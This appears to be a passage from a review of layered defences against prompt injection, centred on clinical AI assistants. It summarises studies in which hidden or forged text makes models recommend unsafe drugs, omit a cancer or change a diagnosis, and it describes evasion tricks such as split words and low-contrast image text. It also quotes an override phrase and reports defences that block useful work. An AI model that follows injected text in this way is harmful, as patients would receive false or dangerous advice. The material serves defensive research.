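Each number in the product has to be the failure rate among attacks that got past the earlier layers. For example, *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that the last of three layers stopped about 60% of the attacks that had passed the first two. Researchers more often test a layer alone, and multiplying rates measured that way can greatly overstate the security of the whole system.

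Suppose the permission check and the clinician's approval screen both look up the recipient in the same directory, and the attacker has altered an entry. Any malicious message that passes the check will also get past the clinician. The last factor rises from 0.1 to 1, so a single letter succeeds 3% of the time instead of 0.3%. With a hundred independent letters, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 95%.

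Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that see the same input. If they fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both fail is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. For the hospital's last two layers, this comes to 0.02 + 0.12ρ. A correlation of 0.3 therefore raises the chance that both fail from 2% to 5.6%, and a letter's overall chance from 0.3% to 0.84%. Two layers can't fail together more often than the better one fails alone, so with these failure rates a letter's chance could not exceed 1.5%. To reach 3%, the attacker has to aim at the shared flaw, which makes the clinician's usual 10% irrelevant.

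*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured such correlations among five software checks on an agent's proposed actions: a set of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges. The table shows how many of 560 dangerous actions got past each of two pairs of checks.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
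| Text patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge only halved the misses, but it would have cut them to about a tenth if the judges' errors had been independent. Using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage. On the stricter of Yang's two scoring rules, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while the patterns combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

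This is probably partly because some dangerous actions are hard for any judge to recognise. Software engineers met a similar problem decades ago. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson had programmers independently write programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance.

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to its value in a stack. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the patterns alone missed 20% fewer actions, but the new rules caught nothing that a stack of three judges had missed. One judge often answered "review", which passes the decision to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those answers counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The lower rate holds only if the reviewer is attentive, and the hospital may not have such a reviewer.

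Yang's result is encouraging for infrastructure controls, but nobody in the test was trying to evade the checks. An attacker who knows the patterns can write an action that none of them matches. The developers had also adjusted the patterns using two of the three sets of test actions. On the third, which covered cloud systems and similar infrastructure, the patterns missed 52.9%. Yang detected no correlation between the patterns and the judges, but could not establish that they were independent.

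Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks on a small model. In every comparison precise enough to tell, estimates based on the safeguards' separate results understated how many attacks got past the combined safeguards. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, illustrates how large the error could be. Its attack success rate, which was modelled rather than measured, is 0.045% if the layers are independent and about 8% if the correlation between them is 0.7.

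### The cheapest path

So far the attacker has had only one route. Suppose there are three: emailing a letter to the open referral inbox costs 1 unit of effort, planting text on a website the assistant consults costs 4, and taking over a staff account costs 7. If all three lead to the same result, a rational attacker chooses the cheapest, so the difficulty of attacking the hospital is

min(1, 4, 7) = 1

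| Change | Inbox | Website | Staff account | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Triple the cost of taking over an account | 1 | 4 | 21 | 1 |
| Close the inbox to strangers | closed | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Close the inbox and triple the website's cost | closed | 12 | 7 | 7 |

Making the staff account three times as hard to compromise doesn't help, because the attacker was going to use an easier route anyway. Closing the inbox raises the minimum effort for an attack to 4. Protecting the website is then worthwhile, but only until attacking through it takes more effort than compromising the staff account.

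The attack that takes the least effort per attempt doesn't always take the least effort per success. If a letter takes 1 unit of effort and works 0.3% of the time, the attacker needs about 333 units per success. With a website that takes 4 units and works 2% of the time, the attacker needs only 200. The effort also differs between attackers. An employee with a grudge already has a staff account, so the route that takes a stranger 7 units takes that employee almost no effort.

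Controls that cover every entry path depend less on knowing which path is easiest to attack. Removing the assistant's message tool blocks messages however the injected text arrived, whereas authenticating senders affects only the inbox. A hospital without that knowledge should therefore start by restricting the tools and network exits that all the paths share.

Attack graphs can help defenders find routes they have overlooked. *AgentLens* (2026) maps an agent's components and guardrails, then searches for paths from text an attacker can control to security-critical operations. *ATAG* (2025) chains attack steps so that the result of one is a precondition of the next, and scores each path by the risk of its final goal. To find the path that takes the least money or time, a hospital would also need to know how much each step takes. Published measurements of this appear to be scarce.

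### Lowering the odds or closing a route

Classifiers, model training and human review make each attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker who makes enough attempts can still expect to succeed. If the hospital adds a classifier that independently catches 90% of attacks, the chance that a malicious letter succeeds falls from 0.3% to 0.03%, and the chance of at least one success in a hundred letters falls from 26% to 3%.

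Removing the message tool sets one factor in the product to zero, so sending a million letters gives the attacker no better chance of using that tool than sending one. The attacker has to find a different exit or a flaw in the control. Other controls close only some exits. An egress allowlist blocks most of the internet but leaves the approved services reachable, as EchoLeak showed.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two kinds of control in a test where attackers tried to extract secrets from a model. A fixed output filter, used alone, prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. A stack of defences that relied on the model, without the filter, still leaked, but less severely than its parts. Its worst leak in 5,000 attacks scored 0.10 on a severity scale up to 1, while each of those defences alone had leaks that scored 0.9 or more. The filter's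 task was fairly easy, because software can check for a known secret more reliably than it can check whether a dose is right.

The length of the test also mattered. One model-reliant defence leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277 rounds, so a short test would have understated its leak rate by a factor of about ten.

### Experiments that switch layers on and off

Researchers usually measure what a layer contributes by removing it and rerunning the test, which is called an ablation. Few ablations cover infrastructure controls, and studies of correlated failure are even rarer. Yang found only one earlier study that measured it in a stack of defences, and that study covered jailbreaks. Tallam leaves testing his layered architecture on a live agent benchmark for future work. Even in Kearns's clinical test, the improvement can be only partly attributed to particular controls.

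*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) tests every combination of three layers, including an input classifier and an output audit. Attacks succeeded 71.4% of the time with no defence. Used alone, the layers reduced this to 44.2%, 51.8% and 38.6%. If each layer cut the success rate by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, 17.3% of attacks would succeed against all three. The measured rate was 11.3%, so the layers seem to have compensated for one another's weaknesses.

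In a system of cooperating agents, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) combines signed messages, checks on text passed between agents, narrower privileges and anomaly detection. Together they reduced the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. The attacks that still succeeded included direct injections with unfamiliar structures that got past a classifier.

Removing a layer can give a misleading answer, because something else has to handle the inputs that the layer would have judged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, show this with their own gateway for tool calls. Early stages settle the clear cases and send borderline ones to a classifier, and the gateway blocks almost everything that remains unresolved. In a test with 25,000 prompts, 7,453 reached the classifier. The apparent effect of switching it off depended on what "off" meant:

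| What happens to the borderline prompts | Decisions that change |
|---|---|
| The gateway treats them as allowed, subject to its later checks | 674 |
| They stay unresolved, and the gateway blocks most of them | 135 |
| The gateway uses its own fallback for a missing classifier | 12 |

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş then made the classifier return the same label for every prompt. Always returning "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, while always returning "benign" changed 140, all for the worse. The classifier could therefore affect at most 152 decisions, all of them on attacks, so even a perfect classifier in that position could do no better than one that labeled every prompt malicious. Replacing the original classifier with a much stronger model made almost no difference.

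In a review of 19 layered defences, 16 evaluations measured parts' contributions by removing or isolating them, and none replaced a part's output with a fixed answer. A hospital that pays for an extra classifier should run both tests, since the rest of the system may not use the classifier's output.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on 1,167 cases, switching its three parts on and off in all eight combinations. The path check and the permission check each stopped every AgentDojo attack on its own, so combining them could not lower the attack success rate further. A fixed set of attacks can't show whether the second check is redundant or would help against a stronger attacker.

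A layer of control can make another layer usable even if it stops no additional attacks. The third part of PACE, which adapts calls at the point where they run, did this on MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions. The agent refused 99.3% of cases with the permission check alone and 1.6% with both parts. No attacks succeeded in either setup.

### What stacking costs in completed work

Legitimate tasks also have to pass through every layer. If three layers each let 90% of legitimate tasks through and their errors are independent, only 73% get past all three. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack of jailbreak safeguards refused 83% of harmless requests, more than the 60% implied by the safeguards' separate results.

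Delay seems to be a smaller problem. The four controls in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds.

The largest losses occur when an agent has to change its plan partway through. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 such tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. For example, a payment may require a one-time code that arrives by email, so the agent has to follow a legitimate instruction it couldn't have foreseen. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as in AgentDojo, where only 6 of the 97 tasks need this kind of replanning.

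The table shows the share of tasks completed when there is no attack, followed by the attack success rate. DRIFT writes constraints based on the user's request at the start, then uses a validator to check whether later departures from the plan are acceptable.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% / 37.8% | 51.7% / 20.6% | 60.0% / 11.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
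| Progent | 6.7% / 1.7% | 25.0% / 1.6% | 13.3% / 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% / 0.8% | 36.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 3.1% |

CaMeL's zero attack success rate means little here, because the agent completed no tasks either. Its program was written in advance and could not handle unexpected steps. Progent can update its permissions, but it often assigned the wrong permissions when it had more tools to choose from. Over a long task, these errors accumulated until Progent had blocked nearly every useful tool.

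DRIFT did best of the three, though three of AgentDyn's six authors also helped develop DRIFT. In an earlier test by its developers, reported in *DRIFT* (2025), it completed 17.8% of the six open-ended AgentDojo tasks, while CaMeL completed none.

Other teams' results on AgentDyn vary. In the PACE tests, which used newer models, CaMeL completed at most 3.75% of tasks and DRIFT between 13% and 30%. CaMeL did far better in the SARA tests, and it is unclear why. PACE itself completed 61% to 74% of tasks on the full benchmark, nearly as many as an undefended agent. This suggests that outside enforcement doesn't have to reduce task completion so much, although the result comes from PACE's own developers, and PACE did much worse on their smaller ablation set.

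Li, Wen and colleagues also told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, because agents kept stopping to ask. Letting a person approve unexpected steps might recover some of the lost work, but it would mean more approval requests.

### How much to leave to the model

The companies that train models don't claim that training will solve prompt injection. Narisetty and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The developers argue that model-level defences prevent many attacks without getting in the way of the work. Anthropic makes a similar case for the classifier that replaced most of Claude Code's approval prompts, because it caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did.

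AgentDyn provides some of the best evidence for this view. Meta SecAlign, a model that Meta trained to resist injections, completed 55% of the tasks, about as many as undefended GPT-4o. Attacks against Meta SecAlign succeeded 9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no added defence, completed 72% of the tasks, and attacks that Li, Wen and colleagues adapted to the tasks succeeded against it 3% of the time. They conclude that training may be the more practical defence.

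Defenses can fail more often against a stronger attacker. Li, Wen and colleagues describe their attacks as relatively weak against the newest models. Narisetty and colleagues report that adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues beat Meta SecAlign 96% of the time.

Such attackers are the main argument for relying on enforcement outside the model. If a rule blocks an action, attackers can't unblock it by rewording the injected text, however many times they try. David C agrees, and lists techniques for helping the model tell data from instructions under the heading "Make it harder". He warns against filters that look for known malicious phrases. He also cites a design rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

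For the hospital assistant, the second argument is stronger. Its tasks are few and predictable, so staff can write narrow permissions without the losses seen on AgentDyn. Narrow permissions are harder to write for a general-purpose agent, so its operator may have to depend more on the model's own resistance, and should then give the agent less access to anything valuable.

Even the hospital should keep its model-level defences. When the hidden line asks only for a false dose in a draft the model is allowed to write, only the model's resistance and the clinician who reads the draft can protect the patient.

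## How injected text affects clinical systems

Injected text can make even an assistant with no tools show a clinician a false dose. Most clinical studies of prompt injection test for this kind of harm by giving a model hostile text and checking whether its medical answer changes.

### Where outside text enters clinical work

Injected text can reach clinical systems through referral letters and other routes. The table lists the main routes and the people who could add text before the hospital's own checks begin.

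| Material | Who could have added text |
|---|---|
| Referral letter | Staff at the practice, or the author of anything they attached |
| Portal message or intake form | The patient, or anyone using the patient's account |
| Scanned document | Whoever wrote, printed or scanned it |
| X-ray, scan or photograph | The outside imaging provider, or anyone who handled the disc or server |
| Imported clinical note | Staff at another hospital, or the author of an earlier note they copied |
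| Retrieved guideline | The publisher, or anyone who can change the hospital's copy |

Images can carry text. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) describe how an outside radiologist's images reach a hospital on an unprotected CD or DVD, or through a server that may be poorly protected. Someone with access to the disc or server could add a line of text to an image.

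Progress notes often contain text copied from earlier notes and other systems, according to *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026). A planted sentence could therefore end up under the name of a clinician who never wrote it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies imported notes and external documents as routes into an assistant connected to the health record.

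Some patients now bypass the hospital's systems. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their health records to a chatbot (TechTarget, *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?*, 2026). A patient may then act on an answer that no clinician has seen.

### Harm without a tool call

When an assistant only gives advice, the clinician carries out the harmful action. A clinician who accepts a wrong dose signs the order with their own login, so the order passes the permission check and looks legitimate in the log. If the assistant leaves something out, the error is even harder to catch because the clinician sees nothing to question.

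In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of manipulation on the open model Gemma-3-27B, using 50 hospital discharge letters and 19 medical images. In one attack, they hid instructions to be reassuring in the middle of a letter, presented as a "style guide". The model's normal summary of one letter named a kidney cancer and the patient's other illnesses, but its summary of the manipulated version left them all out and offered general reassurance.

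Two physicians judged a sample of 234 answers from the study and flagged almost none of the omissions. They seem to have read the answers without the original letters. A clinician who checked the letter would find the cancer, but checking takes up the time the summary was supposed to save.

In another attack, the injected text promoted nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. The model never recommended nifedipine after reading a clean letter. When the letter contained a hidden prescribing note, the model recommended the drug in 35 of 50 cases, and in 30 it cited an "institutional prescribing note", which might make a clinician suspicious. When the injected text imitated the control markers in a model's input, the model recommended nifedipine in all 50 cases, listing it among other drugs of its class and never mentioning an instruction.

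Hauke and colleagues' own defence translates the model's internal activations into plain language for a second model to check. It caught 98% of the omissions caused by the style guide, compared with 4% when the second model was given only the answers. But it caught just 7 of the 50 most covert drug recommendations. It also needs access to the model's activations, which a hospital renting a hosted assistant usually doesn't have.

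### Unsafe advice in simulated dialogues

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran 216 simulated conversations between a patient and a model, half with an injection and half without. They wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one three times per condition on each of three lightweight commercial models. In one scenario, a patient with a tension headache asks for treatment, and the attacker wants the model to recommend oxycodone, a strong opioid. In another, the attacker wants the model to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient.

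Each conversation had six turns:

1. The patient describes a complaint.
2. The model assesses it.
3. The patient asks for treatment, and software adds the injected text to this message.
4. The model gives its main recommendation.
5. The patient asks whether it is safe.
6. The model gives follow-up advice.

For the milder scenarios, the injected text used the patient's details to make the unsafe recommendation seem reasonable. For the most dangerous ones, it cited invented guidelines or meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results). An attack counted as successful if the model gave the unsafe recommendation at turn four.

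| Model | Unsafe main recommendation | Still unsafe at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| All three | 102 of 108 (94.4%) | 75 of 108 (69.4%) |

Without an injection, the models gave an unsafe main recommendation in 4 of 108 conversations, although another passage in the paper counts only one. The injection therefore caused most of the unsafe recommendations at turn four. The follow-up figures for opioids are less clear, because models gave inappropriate opioid advice in 18 of 36 attacked conversations and in 10 of 36 without an attack.

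Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts, while the other two models recommended it in all six of theirs. The abstract gives a success rate of 91.7% for "extremely high-harm" scenarios, but the paper seems to have swapped two of its harm groups. It lists five such scenarios, or 45 attacked conversations, and the three thalidomide refusals appear to be the only failed attacks among them, which would make the rate 93.3%.

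In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, five times each. This time the hidden instructions came with the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet recommended it in four, and in the fifth it first used the injected content and then corrected itself. None of the models recommended the drug without an injection.

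These results show that the attack can work on flagship models, but five runs are too few to estimate precisely how often it does. An attack with a true success rate of 55% would still succeed in all five runs about one time in twenty. The 94.4% figure also applies only to these 12 scenarios, which the researchers chose for the study. Newer models have replaced all six that they tested.

No clinician took part in the conversations. In practice, a patient would need a prescription for thalidomide or oxycodone, and the prescriber would have a chance to stop the harm. Red ginseng needs no prescription, and attacks that promoted it succeeded in 45 of 45 conversations, including some about cancer and bleeding. For patients who use a chatbot alone, these less dramatic attacks may be the more realistic danger.

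### An attacker inside the browser

The flagship test simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, that alters a message on its way to the model. This puts the attacker in a very strong position, because the extension can read that the patient is pregnant and write in the patient's name, and the model receives the altered text as an ordinary user message. An extension with this access could often also rewrite the model's reply on the screen, in which case even a model that resisted every injection would not protect the patient.

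Like most tests of prompt injection, the study starts with the injected text already in the model's input, so its success rates don't account for the difficulty of getting it there. If one patient in 10,000 had a malicious extension of this kind, a 94.4% success rate would mean unsafe advice for about 94 patients in a million. The study has no data on how common such extensions are or how hard it is to get a patient to install one.

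Lee and colleagues write that prompt injections "require no privileged access". This is true of some attacks, such as a hidden instruction on a public web page, but neither of their experiments tested one. Building the prompt on the server would prevent a browser extension from reaching the application's instructions and the patient's record, but the patient's message would still come from the browser, where an extension could reach it.

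Injected advice that sounds clinically reasonable is hard to tell apart from the model's normal output. This is a good argument for relying mainly on entry-path controls, which aim to stop the injection itself, instead of filtering recommendations afterwards.

### Typed and retrieved instructions

An attack success rate treats a misleading citation and a fatal dose alike. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, a benchmark of medical prompt injection first published in February 2026, therefore rate each answer's potential harm from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical or catastrophic). A rating of 2 means the answer could mislead, and 3 means it could cause serious harm. Their main measure is the clinical harm event rate:

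CHER = attacked cases with a harm rating of 3 or 4 ÷ all attacked cases

The benchmark compares direct injections with indirect ones in retrieved documents, such as false guideline updates. Its test set has 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks. A language model judges the answers, and the headline results count an answer as harmful if the verdict is unreadable. This rule matters because more than a quarter of the verdicts across the whole evaluation were unreadable.

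The table shows the clinical harm event rate without a defence. Where there is a range, the lower figure counts only answers the judge rated as seriously harmful, and the higher figure also includes those with unreadable verdicts. MedGemma and Meditron are models with extra medical training.

| Model | Direct injection | Retrieved injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 51–66% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34–87% | 34–38% |
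| MedGemma-27B | 33–67% | 3–27% |
| Meditron-70B | 15–94% | 45–53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | up to 70% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | up to 63% | 0% |

Lee, Jang and Choi report that direct injections generally caused more serious harm than retrieved ones, but for Llama and Meditron the unreadable verdicts leave the size of the difference very uncertain. The difference may also come partly from the medical tasks involved rather than the entry path. In the full benchmark, 600 of the 644 direct attacks concern emergencies, where a wrong answer can easily be dangerous, while 548 of the 582 retrieved attacks concern guidelines and research evidence.

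The results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro come from a small additional check in July 2026. Encouragingly, no retrieved document led either model to an answer that the judge rated as seriously harmful. At the lower threshold of 2, GPT-5.5 still failed in 41% of the retrieved cases. That figure is hard to interpret because the judge classed 52 of the 64 answers as refusals and 26 as at least moderately harmful, so at least 14 answers were both.

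The results can change greatly with a different judge. Among Qwen-2.5-72B's answers to direct injections, the main judge found serious harm in 60% of those for which it gave a readable verdict, while a smaller model from the same family found none. A hospital can use the benchmark to compare assistants under one judge, but it shouldn't read the percentages as estimates of harm to patients.

The benchmark also assumes that the false document has already reached the model. In a side check, three search programs consistently ranked that document in the top three, but each search covered only ten documents. A hospital's collection may hold thousands, and an attacker would first have to get the document into it.

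### Instructions in images and video

In 2024, Clusmann and colleagues provided early evidence that injected text can make a model miss a cancer. They gave four models images from 18 patients with confirmed tumours, including CT scans, ultrasound images, tissue slides and photographs of skin. They injected an instruction to name the organ but say it looked healthy, placing it in the prompt, in the image itself, or in an image shown just before.

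GPT-4o missed 22% of the tumours without an injection and 89% with one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%. Some of the text was tiny or almost the same colour as the background, so a radiologist could easily overlook it. This hidden text worked about as well as clearly visible text against GPT-4o, but low contrast made it less effective against the Claude models.

Adding a second copy of the model to look for malicious content made no significant difference for three of the four models. The second copy received the same image, so the same text could mislead it. Even without an attack, the models missed between 17% and 41% of tumours that doctors considered highly suspicious, so none was fit to make the diagnosis alone.

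*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 100 video clips of surgery and endoscopy. The models' tasks included spotting bleeding, polyps and objects left inside the patient. False text on the screen throughout the clip reduced accuracy from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 65% to 24% for OpenAI's o4-mini-high. When the text appeared only briefly at the start, Gemini's accuracy fell to 71%.

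The attacker in this study sits between the endoscopy unit and the model, and could perhaps replace the video as well as add text. The surgeon might never see the added text, because the attacker could insert it after the video splits into separate feeds for the surgeon and the model. But the surgeon would still see the operation, and could notice bleeding that the model missed.

### False notes that read like clinical judgement

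Sakib and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B and the older Llama-3.3-70B. They added one passage to the end of a patient's record and counted how often a correct answer changed to the wrong option the attacker had chosen. Two of their eight attacks gave the model an instruction, and the other six used persuasion, such as a note that attributed the wrong treatment to a team of specialists. Such a note caused a system to recommend reassurance instead of preventive medication for a newborn exposed to HIV.

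The attacks succeeded 29% of the time with Qwen and 52% with Llama on questions from a US medical licensing exam. Dividing the work among several agents that discuss the case made little consistent difference. One such system lowered the attack success rate with Qwen to 22%, while another raised the rate with Llama to 61%. All the agents read the same record, so the false note could mislead most of them at once.

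The best existing defences stopped both attacks that used instructions. Against the specialist note, the most effective defence still let 31% of attacks through with Qwen and 44% with Llama. A detector that looks for commands finds none in such a note, which reads like what clinicians write every day. These attacks are close to ordinary forgery, and some of the notes might fool a doctor too.

Other work suggests that the apparent source matters. A study summarised by the University of Nebraska Medical Center found that models were more likely to accept medical misinformation written in an authoritative tone, and that medically trained models did worse than general ones. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could repeat harmful next steps from a clinician's misleading input, so a mistaken clinician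 could cause the same kind of error as an attacker.

When Sakib and colleagues asked a misled model to check the injected passage against the patient's symptoms and test results, it rejected the passage in 84–89% of cases. They used this result to build a defence that separates the findings in a record from the judgements, removes any judgement that the findings don't support, and then has the system decide again. The defence reduced attack success to 4–7% and barely changed accuracy on clean records.

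The defence still relies on a model to sort and check the sentences. It also treats the findings as evidence, so a forged test result could be harder to catch than a forged opinion. Sakib and colleagues did not examine how an attacker would get either into the record.

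## What access controls achieved in clinical tests

Few clinical studies show what access controls can do against prompt injection. The studies of medical advice and false notes put hostile text straight into the model's input. Maiti matched his controls to known attacks but didn't run any of them. Kearns attacked a working application that writes medical reports, rebuilt it with tighter access controls and attacked it again.

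### The original design and the redesign

The application produces a PDF report on a hospital visit. For a Covid-19 visit, it runs Covid-Net, a conventional image classifier that estimates from a chest X-ray whether the patient has the disease, and searches reference X-rays for similar cases. A language model then writes the report from these results and the clinical notes. All the patient records were synthetic, and the X-rays came from a public research dataset.

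The baseline reproduces the application's original design. A single agent has every tool, and the user's browser holds the data that goes into the prompt. The application also opens one conversation at startup and reuses it for every request, so an injection in one user's request can reveal another patient's report.

The redesign follows TRiSM, a framework for managing AI risks from the research firm Gartner. It divides the work among four agents:

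1. The router reads the request and chooses the agents and tools for that type of visit. It sees no patient data.
2. The patient search agent retrieves the record and passes on only the fields the other agents need.
3. The X-ray agent, used only for Covid-19 visits, runs Covid-Net and searches the reference collection. It has no access to the patient's demographic details.
4. The document agent writes the report.

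The server builds every prompt from the database, and each agent makes a single call and keeps no conversation. A policy file lists the tools each agent may use, and the software blocks and logs all other calls. The redesign also includes a detector that screens the text of each request for injections, and a final check for unauthorised tool calls.

### 500 attacks along three paths

Kearns wrote 20 attack scenarios for each of three attackers, who each had one path into the system. In May and June 2026, Kearns ran every scenario once with each of five small commercial models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano). That made 300 attacks on the baseline and 200 on the redesign. An attack counted as successful if it changed the output in the direction the attacker wanted.

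| Entry path | What the attacker can do | ASR, baseline | ASR, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Add text to an X-ray record that the search returns | 31% | 10% |
| Data fields | Write in the free-text fields of a patient's visit | 42% | 25% |
| Browser | Edit a request on its way to the server | 59% | Removed |

The redesign removed the browser path by keeping text from the browser out of every prompt. Kearns had nothing to test there, so doesn't report the result as a measured 0%. In the baseline, some attacks through the browser, such as swapping the visit's identification number for another, worked almost every time, whichever model was used.

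On the other two paths, the redesign stopped 43 attacks that had worked against the baseline, but five that had failed against the baseline succeeded against it. Those five may be due to chance, since a model's output can vary from run to run and Kearns ran each attack only once.

The evidence is stronger for the knowledge base than for data fields. The same 20 scenarios went to all five models, so 100 trials are not 100 independent observations. When Kearns counted each scenario once, 13 of the knowledge-base scenarios worked against fewer models after the redesign and one worked against more. For data fields, ten worked against fewer models and two against more. If the redesign made no difference, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would still occur about 4% of the time.

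No model resisted attacks on all three paths. With the redesign, the success rate of attacks through data fields ranged from 15% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 35% against GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model faced only 20 attacks on each path, too few to establish which model is safest.

### Results by the attacker's goal

Kearns also sorted the knowledge-base and data-field attacks by their goals. The last row of the table combines the three rows above it.

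| Attacker's goal | Trials per design | ASR, baseline | ASR, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through the knowledge base | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis through data fields | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report's content | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |
| All goals outside the report task | 120 | 21.7% | 2.5% |

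Attacks aimed outside the report task almost stopped working. Seven disclosed patient records in the baseline, and none did in the redesign. The three remaining disclosures revealed only information such as the system prompt or the list of tools. With only 25 trials, however, the true rate of patient-record disclosure could still be as high as 13%.

The effect of a single control is clearest in the tool-use attacks. The redesign stopped seven that had succeeded before. In six of them, the model still followed the injected text and tried to make the call, but the policy file blocked it because the model no longer had the necessary permission. In the seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't attempt the call.

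Attacks that sought a false diagnosis were much more successful, accounting for 32 of the 35 that still succeeded. The access controls barely reduced their success through data fields, from 23 attacks to 22 in 30 trials.

The overall fall in the data-field success rate from 42% to 25% therefore depends heavily on the mix of attacks. Kearns aimed only 30 of the 100 data-field trials at the diagnosis. The redesign reduced the number of successes by 17 overall, but by only 1 in those 30 trials. If all 100 trials had targeted the diagnosis and succeeded at the same rates as those 30, the overall success rate would have fallen only from 77% to 73%.

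### Why permissions don't stop a false diagnosis

The redesign withholds from the hijacked agent data or a tool that an attacker needs to disclose another patient's record, but a false diagnosis requires no extra permission. The document agent has to read the clinical notes and state a diagnosis, so it can write "Covid-19 negative" whether that reflects the evidence or a planted note. The hospital's sample policy has the same weakness, since it lets the assistant save a draft with a false dose.

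The most successful injections also resembled medical text. Two were written as physicians' notes that told the model to report a particular probability of Covid-19, and they worked against every model in both designs. A note in the knowledge base claimed that a radiologist had verified a different result, and cited an invented quality-assurance ticket. It worked against four of the five models even after the redesign.

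The detector did little against such notes. It adds up three scores: how closely the text resembles 55 known injection phrases, how unusual it is compared with harmless examples, and how many suspicious keywords it contains. It rejected only two of the 20 data-field scenarios, including one that began "IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS". A physician's note with a false probability contains no such command. Splitting up words also got past the detector, and a split-word instruction to report the patient as negative worked against four models in each design.

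The redesign reduced the number of successful false-diagnosis attacks through the knowledge base from 24 to 10. Kearns suggests that this is because the X-ray agent reads the retrieved record and passes only a structured result to the document agent, which leaves less room for an instruction. Clinical notes, by contrast, go directly to the document agent. This explanation fits the earlier design patterns in which a separate model reads hostile text and can return only a restricted answer. But Kearns didn't log how the agents handled the retrieved text, so the explanation is untested.

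### Accuracy, cost and limits

Kearns generated another 800 reports without attacks, 400 with each design. A report counted as accurate if the application used the right tools, filled in every mandatory field, invented nothing and represented the Covid-19 results correctly. Accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5% with the redesign. The median time per report rose by 5 to 72 seconds, depending on the model and the type of visit. For four of the five models, the cost per report rose by no more than 20%.

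Tighter access therefore didn't reduce useful work here, unlike in many of the benchmark tests of general-purpose agents. This may be partly because a medical report follows the same few steps every time, so a developer can decide in advance what each agent needs. Giving each agent a smaller job may also have helped.

It is harder to tell which controls reduced the attacks. Of the 43 attacks that the redesign stopped, the policy file accounts for six and the detector for at most six. The other 31 may have been stopped by building prompts on the server, splitting the data between agents, the final check or the models' own behaviour. Kearns can't separate these effects because the redesign introduced all the controls together. A single agent with tighter permissions would be a useful comparison. The baseline also took its prompt data from the browser, so a hospital that already builds its prompts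 on the server should expect a smaller improvement.

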